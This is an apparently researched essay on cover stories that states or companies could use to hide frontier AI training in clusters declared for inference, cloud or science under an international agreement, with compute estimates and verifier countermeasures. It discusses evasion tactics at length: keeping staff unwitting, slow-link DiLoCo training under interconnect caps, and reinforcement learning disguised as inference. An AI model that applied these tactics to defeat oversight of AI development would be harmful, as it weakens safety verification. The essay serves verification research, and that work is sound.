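# Cover stories for covert AI training in dual-use computing clusters

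## What a cover story for covert AI training has to achieve

Large AI models run on accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs that do the models' arithmetic much faster than ordinary processors can. A cluster connects many accelerators, from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands, through a network called the interconnect, so that they can work on one problem together. Cloud companies rent out their clusters by the hour, research centers use theirs for climate models and physics simulations, and AI companies use theirs for training and inference. Training uses data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. It can be pretraining, which uses very large collections of text and other material, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score guides the adjustment. Inference runs a finished model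 on new inputs, such as when a chatbot answers a question.

A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, while inference handles many separate requests as they arrive, but the same chips can do both. A dual-use cluster is one that could train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, but whose owner has stated some other purpose for it. Such clusters are common. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, judges that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. An owner who says a big cluster is for something else is usually telling the truth.

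### Why an agreement might limit training

Most proposals for international AI agreements are motivated by fear of a race. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue that countries competing to build the strongest systems may not leave themselves time to develop safeguards, and that an agreement could slow them down. Training is a natural thing to limit because it produces new and more capable models and requires so much hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, base much of their case for hardware controls on the fact that people can copy data and algorithms in minutes but cannot copy a hundred thousand chips.

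Drafters usually express the limit in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The total used to train a model is a rough guide to how capable it will be. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". A treaty could turn such a threshold into a ceiling. The draft text *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists any training run that exceeds its thresholds or escapes monitoring as a violation. Covert training is training that violates such an agreement and that its organizers hide from those who verify compliance.

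An agreement can limit training without restricting inference. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, starts from a proposed halt under which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier research but could keep serving their existing models. A violator could then disguise training as this permitted work. If an agreement shut down every large cluster, violators would have no legitimate use to claim. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat complete shutdown as a last resort for cases where monitoring leaves doubt.

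The owner of a cluster is the state or company that decides what it is for. The operator is the staff or contractor that runs it. The verifier, perhaps an international inspectorate or a rival government, checks compliance. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computation if states adopted them today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make verification possible.

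### Declared and undeclared uses

An owner under such an agreement would have to tell the verifier, in confidence, which large clusters it has and what they do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, bases its whole scheme on these declarations. It covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of high-end chips at work for several months. The verifier has to confirm that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. A declared use can break the agreement because the declaration is false, or because the use is forbidden even though it was declared honestly, as when a company openly serves a model that lacks a required approval. An undeclared use can take place in a data center that the verifier knows about or in one that it doesn't.

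Cover stories apply to known data centers, where they can hide two kinds of violation. Suppose an owner declares that a cluster answers chatbot requests around the clock. If the whole cluster trains instead, the declaration is false. If two thirds of the chips answer requests and the owner doesn't mention that the rest are training, the declaration is true but incomplete, and the training is an undeclared use of a known cluster. The verifier can check for a false declaration by rerunning some of the claimed work or looking for the claimed users. To detect an omission, it needs compute accounting, which means adding up the declared uses and comparing the total with the computing the cluster could have done in the same period. An owner could also combine the two, and Baker and colleagues warn that small violations of different kinds can add up to a large one.

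### What counts as a cover story

A cluster's declared purpose is the use its owner states to staff, inspectors or the public. A cover story is a false declared purpose that explains what those people can see. Technicians see racks, cooling plant, deliveries and alarms, while neighbors see a large building and its power lines. Throughout the training, the story has to give each group an innocent reason for what they see.

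A hidden facility needs no cover story, because its owner hopes that nobody outside will look at it. At frontier scale, that is unlikely to work. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centers larger than about 10 megawatts (MW), which they equate with some 10,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 accelerator. An owner with ten times as much computing power has good reason to leave the building visible and lie about its use.

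A cover story has to deceive some of the staff as well as the verifier, because anyone who knows the truth might report the violation or let it slip in an interview. If the whole staff knew, there could be hundreds of potential witnesses, or over a thousand. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers on three model families: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centers. The cover story divides the workforce into witting staff, who know the cluster's true use, and unwitting staff, who work on the cluster but believe its declared purpose.

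Compartmentalization, which gives people only the part of the work they need, also reduces the number who know a cluster's real purpose, and it is easy to confuse with a cover story. A compartmentalized technician who replaces network cables isn't told what the cluster is for and may wonder. A cover story gives him an explanation that fits what he sees, so he stops wondering. An owner would most likely combine the two methods, since a false purpose is easier to maintain when nobody sees enough to test it. If an inspector asks what the machines do, a technician who was told nothing will say he doesn't know, which gives the inspector a reason to ask someone more senior, while one who believes the cover story will sincerely answer "inference."

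That sincerity is the main thing an owner gains. Baker and colleagues say interviews work to the extent that accomplices cannot lie undetected. An unwitting employee is not lying, so a better interviewer or lie detector would help little, except by drawing out details that do not fit. The gain would also come early in an agreement. Baker and colleagues think that states could set up whistleblower programs and interviews with little preparation, whereas violators could probably get around devices on or beside the chips until substantial research has improved them. A young agreement would therefore rely heavily on the accounts of people, whom a cover story can deceive.

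Keeping staff unwitting also creates a risk. An owner can choose witting staff for their loyalty, watch them and pay them well. An unwitting employee who works out what the cluster is doing has never agreed to keep it secret, and may feel cheated as well as alarmed. According to the draft treaty's notes, whistleblowers may come forward because people inside a secret training run may themselves fear what it could produce.

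Scher lists three kinds of violator: a covert state project, an established AI company that the verifier already knows, and rogue researchers with few resources. States and established companies might need this kind of cover story, because only they have clusters large enough to require an explanation. Much AI research would not need one. Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, too few for any known method to find reliably.

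### A cluster of 100,000 accelerators

The example from here on is a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that draws roughly 100 MW and whose owner declares it to be an inference service. It is large but not exceptional. According to Epoch AI, the biggest AI data center it knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is equal to roughly 700,000 H100s.

The 100 MW figure is round and a little low. It matches Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio exactly, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses Nvidia's datasheet to estimate about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s. Scaling from the New Carlisle site, at about 1.1 gigawatts, gives closer to 160 MW for the same computing power. Newer chips lower the figure, since their performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The arguments below hold whether the cluster draws 100 MW or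 150 MW.

How much training could this cluster do? Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and by the speed of that type of chip, with an assumption about utilization, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H100 peaks at about 1e15 FLOP a second. At 35% utilization over 150 days, which is 12.96 million seconds, the sum is:

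100,000 chips × 1e15 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 12,960,000 seconds ≈ 4.5e26 FLOP

Utilization is the least certain number in the calculation. At 25% the total falls to 3.2e26, and at 50% it rises to 6.5e26. Both totals are close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6e26 for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch put above 1e26. The table uses the same assumptions to compare the cluster with several amounts of training compute.

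| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Days on the whole cluster | Chips needed to finish in 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 | Threshold in the EU AI Act | 3.3 | 2,200 |
| 2.1e25 | Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 | 7 | 4,600 |
| 1e26 | Next power of ten above the EU threshold | 33 | 22,000 |
| 4.6e26 | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 | 152 | 101,000 |
| 5e26 | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | 165 | 110,000 |

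Little public information exists about the training compute of 2026's frontier models. Epoch AI's table of models above 1e25 FLOP includes none from that year, and its summary of findings still lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. Epoch says its Grok 4 estimate rests largely on public statements by xAI, which are often vague. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports 100,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successors to the H100, and Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds a duration of 90 to 120 days. If each GPU only matched an H100 at 35% utilization, the run used between 2.7e26 and 3.6e26 FLOP. The true total was probably higher, since Blackwell chips are faster. Because this estimate relies on press figures, it is considerably weaker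 than one based on disclosed data.

However, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has stated that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 1e26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and many of them considerably less. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones may have used more. If the figure holds even for some models near the frontier, an owner aiming for 1e26 FLOP could use the whole cluster in the example for about a month. Alternatively, the owner could use 22,000 of the 100,000 chips for five months while the rest answered requests from real users, which would make the cover story true for most of the cluster.

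### The argument for a successful cover story

Someone who thinks that a cover story could work has to hold all of the following.

1. The machines can train. A cluster that its owner built, or says it built, for inference or for science has the chips, memory and interconnect to train a frontier model without crippling losses of speed.

2. A declared purpose accounts for what people see. The size of the site, its electricity use, its working rhythm and its staffing all make sense for the stated use. Baker and colleagues give an example of a claim that would not: a major AI company that says it is spending a billion dollars of computing on weather simulations.

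3. Physical traces do not contradict the purpose. Chips and servers produce telemetry, routine measurements such as power draw, utilization and memory use, and from these a verifier can attempt workload classification, which means inferring what kind of work the machines are doing. This premise already has evidence against it, since *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips could detect training hidden in a declared inference workload.

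4. The owner can make the records agree. Scheduling software, usage accounts and invoices all tell the same false story, and the declared uses add up to what the cluster could have done.

5. The owner can keep the contents from the operator's staff. The people who run the machines cannot read the programs and data on them. Confidential computing, a hardware protection that shuts out whoever runs the machine, might provide this. It comes with attestation, a signed statement by the hardware of which software it is running, and a verifier may be able to turn that against the owner.

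6. The training data arrives unnoticed. Someone has to collect it, store it and move it into the cluster without drawing questions.

7. The claimed service has believable users. An inference service of 100,000 accelerators implies customers, traffic and income on a matching scale.

8. So few people know. If the other premises hold, the witting staff can be a small group that the owner has picked and watches closely, and none of them talks.

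The eighth item follows from the others if the few people who know about the training also stay silent. Baker and colleagues accept that a small, well-vetted group could hinder verification that relies on people. They expect AI systems to take over some of the engineering that now needs staff, which would make the group smaller still. They also expect some people to remain, including those who build and maintain data centers. A cover story is aimed mainly at these people.

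Whether a cover story works depends largely on who is looking. A night-shift technician has no instrument that records a rack's power draw many times a second, so the third premise may convince her but not an inspector with a meter. Conversely, an engineer who has worked in inference clusters for ten years may find a new building odd even if its purpose looks plausible on paper. A verifier may therefore detect a cover story that the staff believe. If staff see through the story but say nothing, it can still succeed.

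An owner choosing among ways to cheat will, as Baker and colleagues point out, pick the one that the verifier covers worst. Once the owner has settled on a cover story, however, the verifier has the advantage, because the first seven premises must all hold for as long as the training lasts, and the verifier needs only one to fail. If each had a 90% chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all seven would hold about 48% of the time. This only illustrates how premises that are each likely can be much less likely to hold together. Nobody has measured the actual chances, and they are surely not independent, since an owner who controls the scheduler probably controls the invoices as well. A contradiction can also help the verifier without proving that training took place. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, an ambiguous finding lets the verifier ask for clarification, then investigate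 more closely, and finally demand that the cluster pause.

The sections that follow test the premises in turn, beginning with the machines.

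## Whether inference clusters and scientific supercomputers can train frontier models

A cover story such as serving a chatbot or simulating the climate is useful only if the cluster can also handle a large training run. The accelerators provide most of what such a run needs. An inference cluster may lack a fast enough network between its servers, while a scientific supercomputer more often has too few chips.

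### What a large training run needs

In each step of pretraining, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), work backwards to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass) and then update the parameters. The proposed changes are called gradients. Inference needs only the forward pass.

Training therefore takes far more memory than inference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each have 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 671 gigabytes, which fits on nine H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Training it with Adam, the usual update method, commonly takes four bytes for each parameter and eight more for two running averages of its gradients. That comes to about 8 terabytes, or a hundred H100s, before counting the intermediate results of the forward pass. An owner can spread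 the model over more chips, and a cluster of 100,000 has plenty.

Chips that train one model together have to advance in lockstep. Several copies of the model, each on its own group of chips, process different parts of the batch, then exchange gradients and apply the same update so that the copies stay identical. *Agora* (2026), a paper about training over the internet, lists the conditions that ordinary large-scale training depends on: a fast network with a fixed and known layout, accelerators of a single type, and hardware that belongs to the operator and fails only occasionally. An inference cluster normally meets the last condition but may not meet the other two, because servers that answer separate requests can use different accelerators and need to exchange little data.

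Arithmetic is rarely an obstacle to training AI models on these clusters. Training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and scientific simulation usually needs 64-bit ones, but the accelerators in recent supercomputers handle both. An agreement could change this by capping the chips' speed or precision, although Koopmanschap and Barten found such caps in only two of the eight proposed agreements they compared.

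A training run also has to save checkpoints, which are full copies of its state that let it resume after a failure. For the 671-billion-parameter model, each checkpoint would be about 8 terabytes and take 80 seconds to write at 100 gigabytes a second. An inference cluster mostly reads its model once and keeps it in memory, so its owner may have bought much slower storage. Supercomputers tend to have fast shared file systems already, because long simulations save checkpoints too. An owner who lacks fast storage can add it for much less than the accelerators cost.

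Failures disrupt training more than inference. When one server in a chatbot service breaks, the others keep answering requests, but a broken chip can halt an ordinary training run until the system reconfigures itself. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, simulates clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, a rate it calls aggressive. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every five minutes. In the simulation, 150,000 chips spent 72% of their time on useful work if the run could not continue on fewer chips after a failure, and 88% if it could. With 1.2 million chips, the 88% fell to 58%. For a cluster the size of the example, failures might waste a tenth of the computing, and software alone determines how well a run recovers from them.

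### How much the servers have to communicate

Training and inference differ most in the traffic between groups of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate this traffic for DeepSeek-R1 training and inference. They define a node as a group of accelerators that holds a copy of the model, such as the 72 GPUs of one Nvidia rack.

In training, each node has to send and receive a full set of gradients at every step. They assume two bytes per gradient and ten seconds per step:

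671 billion gradients × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34e12 bytes, sent once and received once per step

2 × 1.34e12 bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7e11 bytes per second

In inference, a node only takes in requests and sends out answers. Both consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and two bytes are enough to encode one:

72 GPUs × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4e6 bytes per second

The results round to 1e11 and 1e6 bytes a second, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. Both are rough estimates, since steps can take much more or less than ten seconds, and 10,000 tokens per second per GPU is near the top of what current hardware achieves on this model. If one estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the two would still differ by a factor of at least 10,000.

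Standard hardware has enough network capacity for both training and inference. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the external network ports of one of these racks, the NVL72, a total capacity of 28.8 terabits (3.6e12 bytes) per second. That is more than ten times the training estimate and about 2.5 million times the inference estimate. An owner who fills a building with such racks and connects all their ports to fast switches has a training cluster, whatever its declared purpose. To build a cluster that could only do inference, the owner would have to leave most of the ports empty or choose much slower switches.

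### An interconnect limit and its prototype

The gap suggests that verifiers could let the owner keep the accelerators but cap the traffic between groups of them, so that the cluster can serve a model but not train one. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on bandwidth or latency, the delay before data arrives. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version of such a system, supervised by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team.

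Their cluster had two nodes with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each, an older type than the H100, and a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link between them. A program on each node reported network traffic to a central database every 15 seconds. They ran permitted and forbidden workloads and compared average traffic over five minutes.

The forbidden workloads were two fine-tuning runs, which continue the training of an existing model. One used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the other a smaller Mixtral model, a mixture-of-experts design in which only part of the network handles each token. Both kept the link busy, averaging roughly 1 to 3 gigabytes a second. Text inference with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged around 10 kilobytes a second, with brief spikes. The measured ratio of fine-tuning to inference traffic is again about 100,000.

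Images and video were a concern because they are much larger than text. Image generation produced the most traffic of the permitted workloads, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes a second at one request every two seconds. Video traffic was lower because each clip takes so much computing that the bursts were widely spaced. Once running, all the permitted workloads stayed under 1 megabyte a second, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose as the limit. Loading the model onto the chips briefly exceeds that limit, so a verifier could allow rare bursts in one direction or have the owner load models through a server that the verifier trusts.

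The proposed limit looks tight for a real service. The researchers estimate that a 72-GPU rack at full speed would need 1.4 megabytes a second for text alone, so a verifier would have to set a higher limit for racks of that size. They say their thresholds apply only to the models and cluster they tested.

Under a hard cap of 1 megabyte a second, sending one set of gradients for the 671-billion-parameter model would take 1.34 million seconds, or more than 15 days, at the end of a training step that should last ten seconds.

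The researchers also tested the obvious countermeasure, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a published method in which each group of chips trains separately for many steps before the groups combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the total traffic of the Llama run fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still appeared as spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes a second and set off the alarm. They put more trust in a second alarm, which goes off when total traffic reaches 2 gigabytes in an hour, because a monitor that samples every 15 seconds can miss short events.

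Under a hard cap, if the groups training the large model exchanged results only every 500 steps, they would compute for 83 minutes and then wait 15 days, so the run would take about 270 times as long as normal. Compressing the exchanges helps up to a point. The Google team found that 4-bit updates did no noticeable harm to a small model, but 2-bit updates raised its validation loss, the error on text outside the training data, by 32%. Cutting the updates from 16 bits to 4 would still leave the run almost 70 times slower than normal.

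The paper lists many of the prototype's limitations. The prototype is software that runs on the owner's machines, so an average developer could falsify its reports. The paper mentions that another group, Amodo, has built a limiter on network cards with their own processors, which would be harder to tamper with. The prototype was tested on only four GPUs, whereas one copy of a model in a production cluster may span dozens of GPUs on many servers. The tests included neither the kind of experiments on which AI companies use much of their computing nor non-AI work such as weather simulation. A limit on traffic between groups of chips would not stop training that fits within one group, and it is unclear how much it would hinder reinforcement learning or LoRA, a technique that trains only a small fraction of a model's parameters. The ratio between the two kinds of traffic generalizes best, because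 the calculation and the measurement agree on it.

### Training over slow links

Without an enforced limit, an inference cluster with a modest network may still be able to train models, and research on training over slow links shows roughly how much efficiency this would lose. Most of that research has a legitimate purpose, such as helping companies combine distant data centers or volunteers pool spare chips over the internet.

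Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model with ordinary methods would take 5,000 years if each participant had a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Methods from the DiLoCo family have made training over the internet feasible for smaller models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs so far on the public internet. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. They compressed each exchange to 1/146 the size of the full gradients and spent only 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing.

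*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained over the internet on 16 separate L40S cards. The L40S has 48 gigabytes of memory and is much weaker than the cards in frontier clusters, so this is the published case closest to training on hardware that an owner might plausibly have bought for inference.

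| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Link | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | Internet | 82% of time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups of 8 or more B200s | Internet, 500 megabits per second down and 110 up | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Google's four-region run (2026) | 12 billion | Data centers in four US regions | 2–5 gigabits per second | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |
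| L40S run (2026) | 2 billion | 16 L40S cards | Internet | Comparable to central training |

The percentages in the table measure only how busy the chips were, but a step of low-communication training can also teach the model less than an ordinary step. According to Epoch AI, going from one DiLoCo group to eight is as harmful as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as one central cluster.

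Suppose the owner in the example divides the 100,000 chips into 1,000 groups of 100, each just large enough to hold the 671-billion-parameter model during training, and connects the groups with a slow network. By the same rule, the penalty is a factor of 3.8, so a 150-day run that would otherwise deliver 4.5e26 FLOP would be worth about 1.2e26. With 100 groups of 1,000 chips, the penalty is about 2.5 and the run would be worth 1.8e26. These rough estimates extrapolate from eight groups to as many as a thousand, and nobody has tested anything close to that. The Google team matched ordinary training with eight groups at up to 9 billion parameters, and saw slightly worse results with 16 groups on its smallest model.

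There is little evidence about quality at larger sizes. The Covenant model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Covenant did worse than Llama 2 on several common-sense tests. The comparison shows that the method works at this size, but it provides little evidence of how much quality the method loses, because Llama 2 came out in 2023 and the two models were trained on different data.

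All these runs are tiny by frontier standards. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1 at 6e22 FLOP, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The same formula gives 4.8e23 FLOP for the Covenant model, about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok-3. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth would not prevent much larger runs over the internet, but expects the projects to stay small because their organizers cannot gather enough chips. The projects' compute has grown about 20-fold a year, against about fivefold for frontier training, and even at those rates they would need five and a half years to catch up. A covert trainer with 100,000 accelerators in one building would already have the chips, so the small size of the public runs is weak evidence that a cluster with a slow network could not train a large model.

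Another weakness of inference clusters is that they may contain several generations of chips. The Google paper trained a small model on two generations of Google's TPUs at once, with the slowest group 18% behind the fastest and some extra variation added on purpose. The model matched one trained by making every group wait for the slowest, and the chips never stood idle. Another experiment added chips for part of the run to imitate capacity that is free at night. Quadrupling the number of chips for half of the computation cut the run to 62% of its original time, almost exactly what perfect scaling would give. The owner of an inference service could in principle train during its quiet hours, though the verifier might then find that the chips had been busier than user traffic could account for.

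These methods have made some researchers doubt that limits on networks will stay effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Ramiah and colleagues' judgment that the usefulness of such limits is "increasingly questionable", since large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth of the bandwidth. It adds that if the trend continues, frontier training could become harder to detect by physical means within a decade. Work on the methods continues. *SPICE* (2026), part of which ran on France's Jean Zay supercomputer, reports better training at a fixed communication budget when each participant sends less data to more partners.

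How much a hundredfold reduction in traffic matters depends on where the limit is set. It would defeat a rule that only denies a cluster the fastest interconnect. If a rule instead holds traffic near what inference needs, training starts out needing 100,000 times more than that, and the reduction still leaves it needing 1,000 times more. Even with the compression reported for the Covenant run, each participant sent about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes, or 5.6 gigabytes an hour, before counting what it received from the others. That is nearly three times the hourly total that triggers the prototype's alarm, for a model a ninth the size of DeepSeek-R1.

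### Reinforcement learning

Everything so far applies to pretraining, but a growing part of training is reinforcement learning, and most of its computing is inference. Generating the model's attempts at its tasks, called rollouts, takes more chip time than adjusting the parameters, because the chips spend much of the generation time waiting for data from memory.

Few estimates exist of how much of the computing used in training is inference. Epoch AI gives a figure for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that the distributed-training company Prime Intellect improved by reinforcement learning in 2025, using more than 800 nodes. The inference part of the network used four times as much computing as the training nodes, or about 80% of the total. The share was that high partly because the system was designed to discard groups of attempts from which the model could learn nothing. It could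 be higher or lower at a frontier company. In its article on power, Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a very large future run to go to rollouts and synthetic data, which are easier to spread over distant sites than pretraining.

If the example cluster had the same split, 80,000 of its chips would generate text and 20,000 would train. Only the training chips would need a fast interconnect. The rest would run a model on inputs and produce tokens, which is what the owner says the cluster does. The two groups also don't have to stay exactly in sync, since the generating chips can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old.

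Reinforcement learning also suits a violator because it starts from an existing model, whereas pretraining starts from scratch. An AI company allowed to keep serving its models under an agreement already has such models on its machines, so it could violate the agreement by improving one of them.

An interconnect limit would still hinder reinforcement learning, at least with a large model, because the generating chips repeatedly need the updated parameters. For the 671-billion-parameter model, each update is 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would take 15 days to transfer at 1 megabyte a second. An ordinary service loads a new model only occasionally, so a cluster that reloads its parameters all day is doing something its declared purpose does not require. Smaller models are easier to update, and an owner who trained only a small fraction of the parameters could send far less.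 Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether limits would stop reinforcement learning in practice. Reinforcement learning is the weakest point of the case for interconnect limits, and it would also be the hardest kind of training for a workload classifier to distinguish from inference.

### Public supercomputers

Unlike inference clusters, scientific supercomputers usually have good interconnects and file systems, because their designers expect a single simulation to run across thousands of chips. Researchers have trained language models on several of them.

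The best-known early case is Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which has about 37,900 AMD MI250X accelerators. In 2023, researchers at the laboratory tested models with 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters. For the largest, they used 3,072 accelerators and reached close to a third of the chips' peak speed, near the 35% assumed for the example cluster. They measured speed but did not train the trillion-parameter model to completion. The study shows that Frontier's hardware suits training large models, and that about 8% of its accelerators were enough to hold a trillion-parameter model in training.

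In 2025 the Swiss AI Initiative, led by the country's two federal institutes of technology, went further and fully trained two models, called Apertus, on the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. It used up to 4,096 of the machine's 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which contains a GPU of the H100's generation. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule of six times parameters times tokens gives 6.3e24 FLOP, a little under a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and about a seventieth of its estimate for Grok-3. Also in 2025, the Latvian company Tilde trained a 30-billion-parameter model on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with the same type of AMD accelerator as Frontier.

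Japan's Fugaku supercomputer runs on ordinary processors, without accelerators. In 2024, a Japanese team used 13,824 of its nodes to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 380 billion tokens. That took about 3e22 FLOP, half the compute used to train INTELLECT-1, which ran on at most 112 GPUs.

Compared with the frontier, these machines are small. One MI250X has a peak of 3.83e14 FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so all of Frontier equals about 14,500 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilization over 150 days:

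14,500 × 1e15 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 12,960,000 seconds ≈ 6.6e25 FLOP

The whole machine could match the estimated training compute of GPT-4 in about seven weeks, but would need nearly three years to match Grok-3's. Alps, with 10,752 chips, would reach 4.9e25 in the same 150 days. JUPITER in Germany, the largest European machine of this kind, has about 24,000 GH200 chips. It would reach about 1.1e26, just above the level that one company says most of its frontier models have stayed under. All three totals assume that nobody else uses the machine for five months. Hundreds of research groups normally share such a system, so shutting them out would be conspicuous, and the allocation records would show it.

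A state could remove the size limit by building a new scientific supercomputer with 100,000 accelerators. No technical feature of the machine would prevent it from training a frontier model, but the state would have to explain why its scientific work needed so many chips.

### What each type of cluster can do

Most large clusters with modern accelerators can train frontier models, though how efficiently depends on the network and the number of chips. The figures above for slow links are uncertain extrapolations.

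| Cluster | What it may lack | Verdict for pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Inference cluster with a fast network between racks | Fast storage, suitable software | Able at little loss |
| Inference cluster with only slow links between groups of chips | Interconnect | Able at a stated cost: perhaps 2.5 to 4 times the compute for the same result, untested at this scale |
| Inference cluster under an enforced limit near 1 megabyte a second | Interconnect | Unable to pretrain a 671-billion-parameter model in useful time with the methods tested so far |
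| Supercomputer with 10,000 to 40,000 accelerators | Enough chips | Able at little loss up to about 1e26 FLOP on the largest machine, with the machine to itself for five months; unable at the scale of Grok-3 without years of work |
| Supercomputer without accelerators | Accelerators | Unable |

Reinforcement learning changes the second and third rows. A slow cluster can handle generation, which is most of the work, if a smaller group of well-connected chips does the training and its updates can reach the slow cluster. Under an enforced limit, this last condition depends on the size of the model.

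The third row holds only if the network limit is enforced. If the limit exists only in the owner's software, a verifier has little more than the owner's promise, and the owner can easily add cables in a building they control. A verifier who relies on a slow network to rule out training has to check the switches and wiring in person, and then make sure that nobody changes them.

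## What each declared purpose explains and what it leaves unexplained

People who work at a large cluster or live nearby can learn that it has many accelerators, uses as much electricity as a town, keeps visitors out, has a fast network between its racks and runs some jobs for weeks. A declared purpose accounts for all of this, but it also implies things that nobody can see from the machine hall, such as a chatbot service's users or a weather center's forecasts. An owner who declares a false purpose has to produce these or explain why they are missing.

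Baker and colleagues call one version of this test a sanity check, in which the verifier asks whether a claimed activity makes sense given the organization's objectives and incentives. They list it among 15 supplementary mechanisms, which are either too narrow or clearly possible to evade. They still see some use in these mechanisms, because evading a weak check may require more accomplices or paperwork, which stronger checks can then expose.

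The owner of the example cluster of 100,000 accelerators could plausibly claim any of four purposes. The unusual clusters used here to test these claims are hypothetical.

### An inference service

Inference explains the chips and the power, since a popular chatbot needs plenty of both. It also explains some secrecy, because users' conversations are private and the model's parameters are worth stealing. It explains long jobs less well. Server software can run for months, but a single job that occupies thousands of chips for a planned number of weeks doesn't look like answering requests.

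If the owner has also linked every rack with a network fast enough for training, that alone is weak evidence of a violation. The ports come with the racks, and the owner may have built the cluster before the agreement or may hope to rent it out later. Some services also need a fast network because they process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another, which requires moving large intermediate results between them.

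The verifier learns more by asking the owner to give up capacity the declared purpose does not need. For instance, it could propose limiting the interconnect between groups of 128 chips, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes. An owner who only serves text could accept this limit with little loss. An owner who refuses has to describe the traffic that needs the extra capacity, and the verifier can then look for it.

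Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the designs of nuclear facilities and visit them during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers to rule out hidden rooms. An inspector on such a visit could also record which switches the owner has ordered, before the owner has a reason to invent an explanation for them.

A service running on 100,000 accelerators should have users, requests and income in proportion. An honest service can fall short because it is new, holds spare capacity for busy hours, or mainly serves the company's own staff.

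### A commercial cloud

Renting out computing would explain almost everything about a covert training cluster. Customers who train permitted models want a fast network and run long jobs, and cloud companies promise them confidentiality. Technicians at an honest cloud company often don't know what customers are running, so technicians who were unaware of the covert training wouldn't find it strange that they didn't know either.

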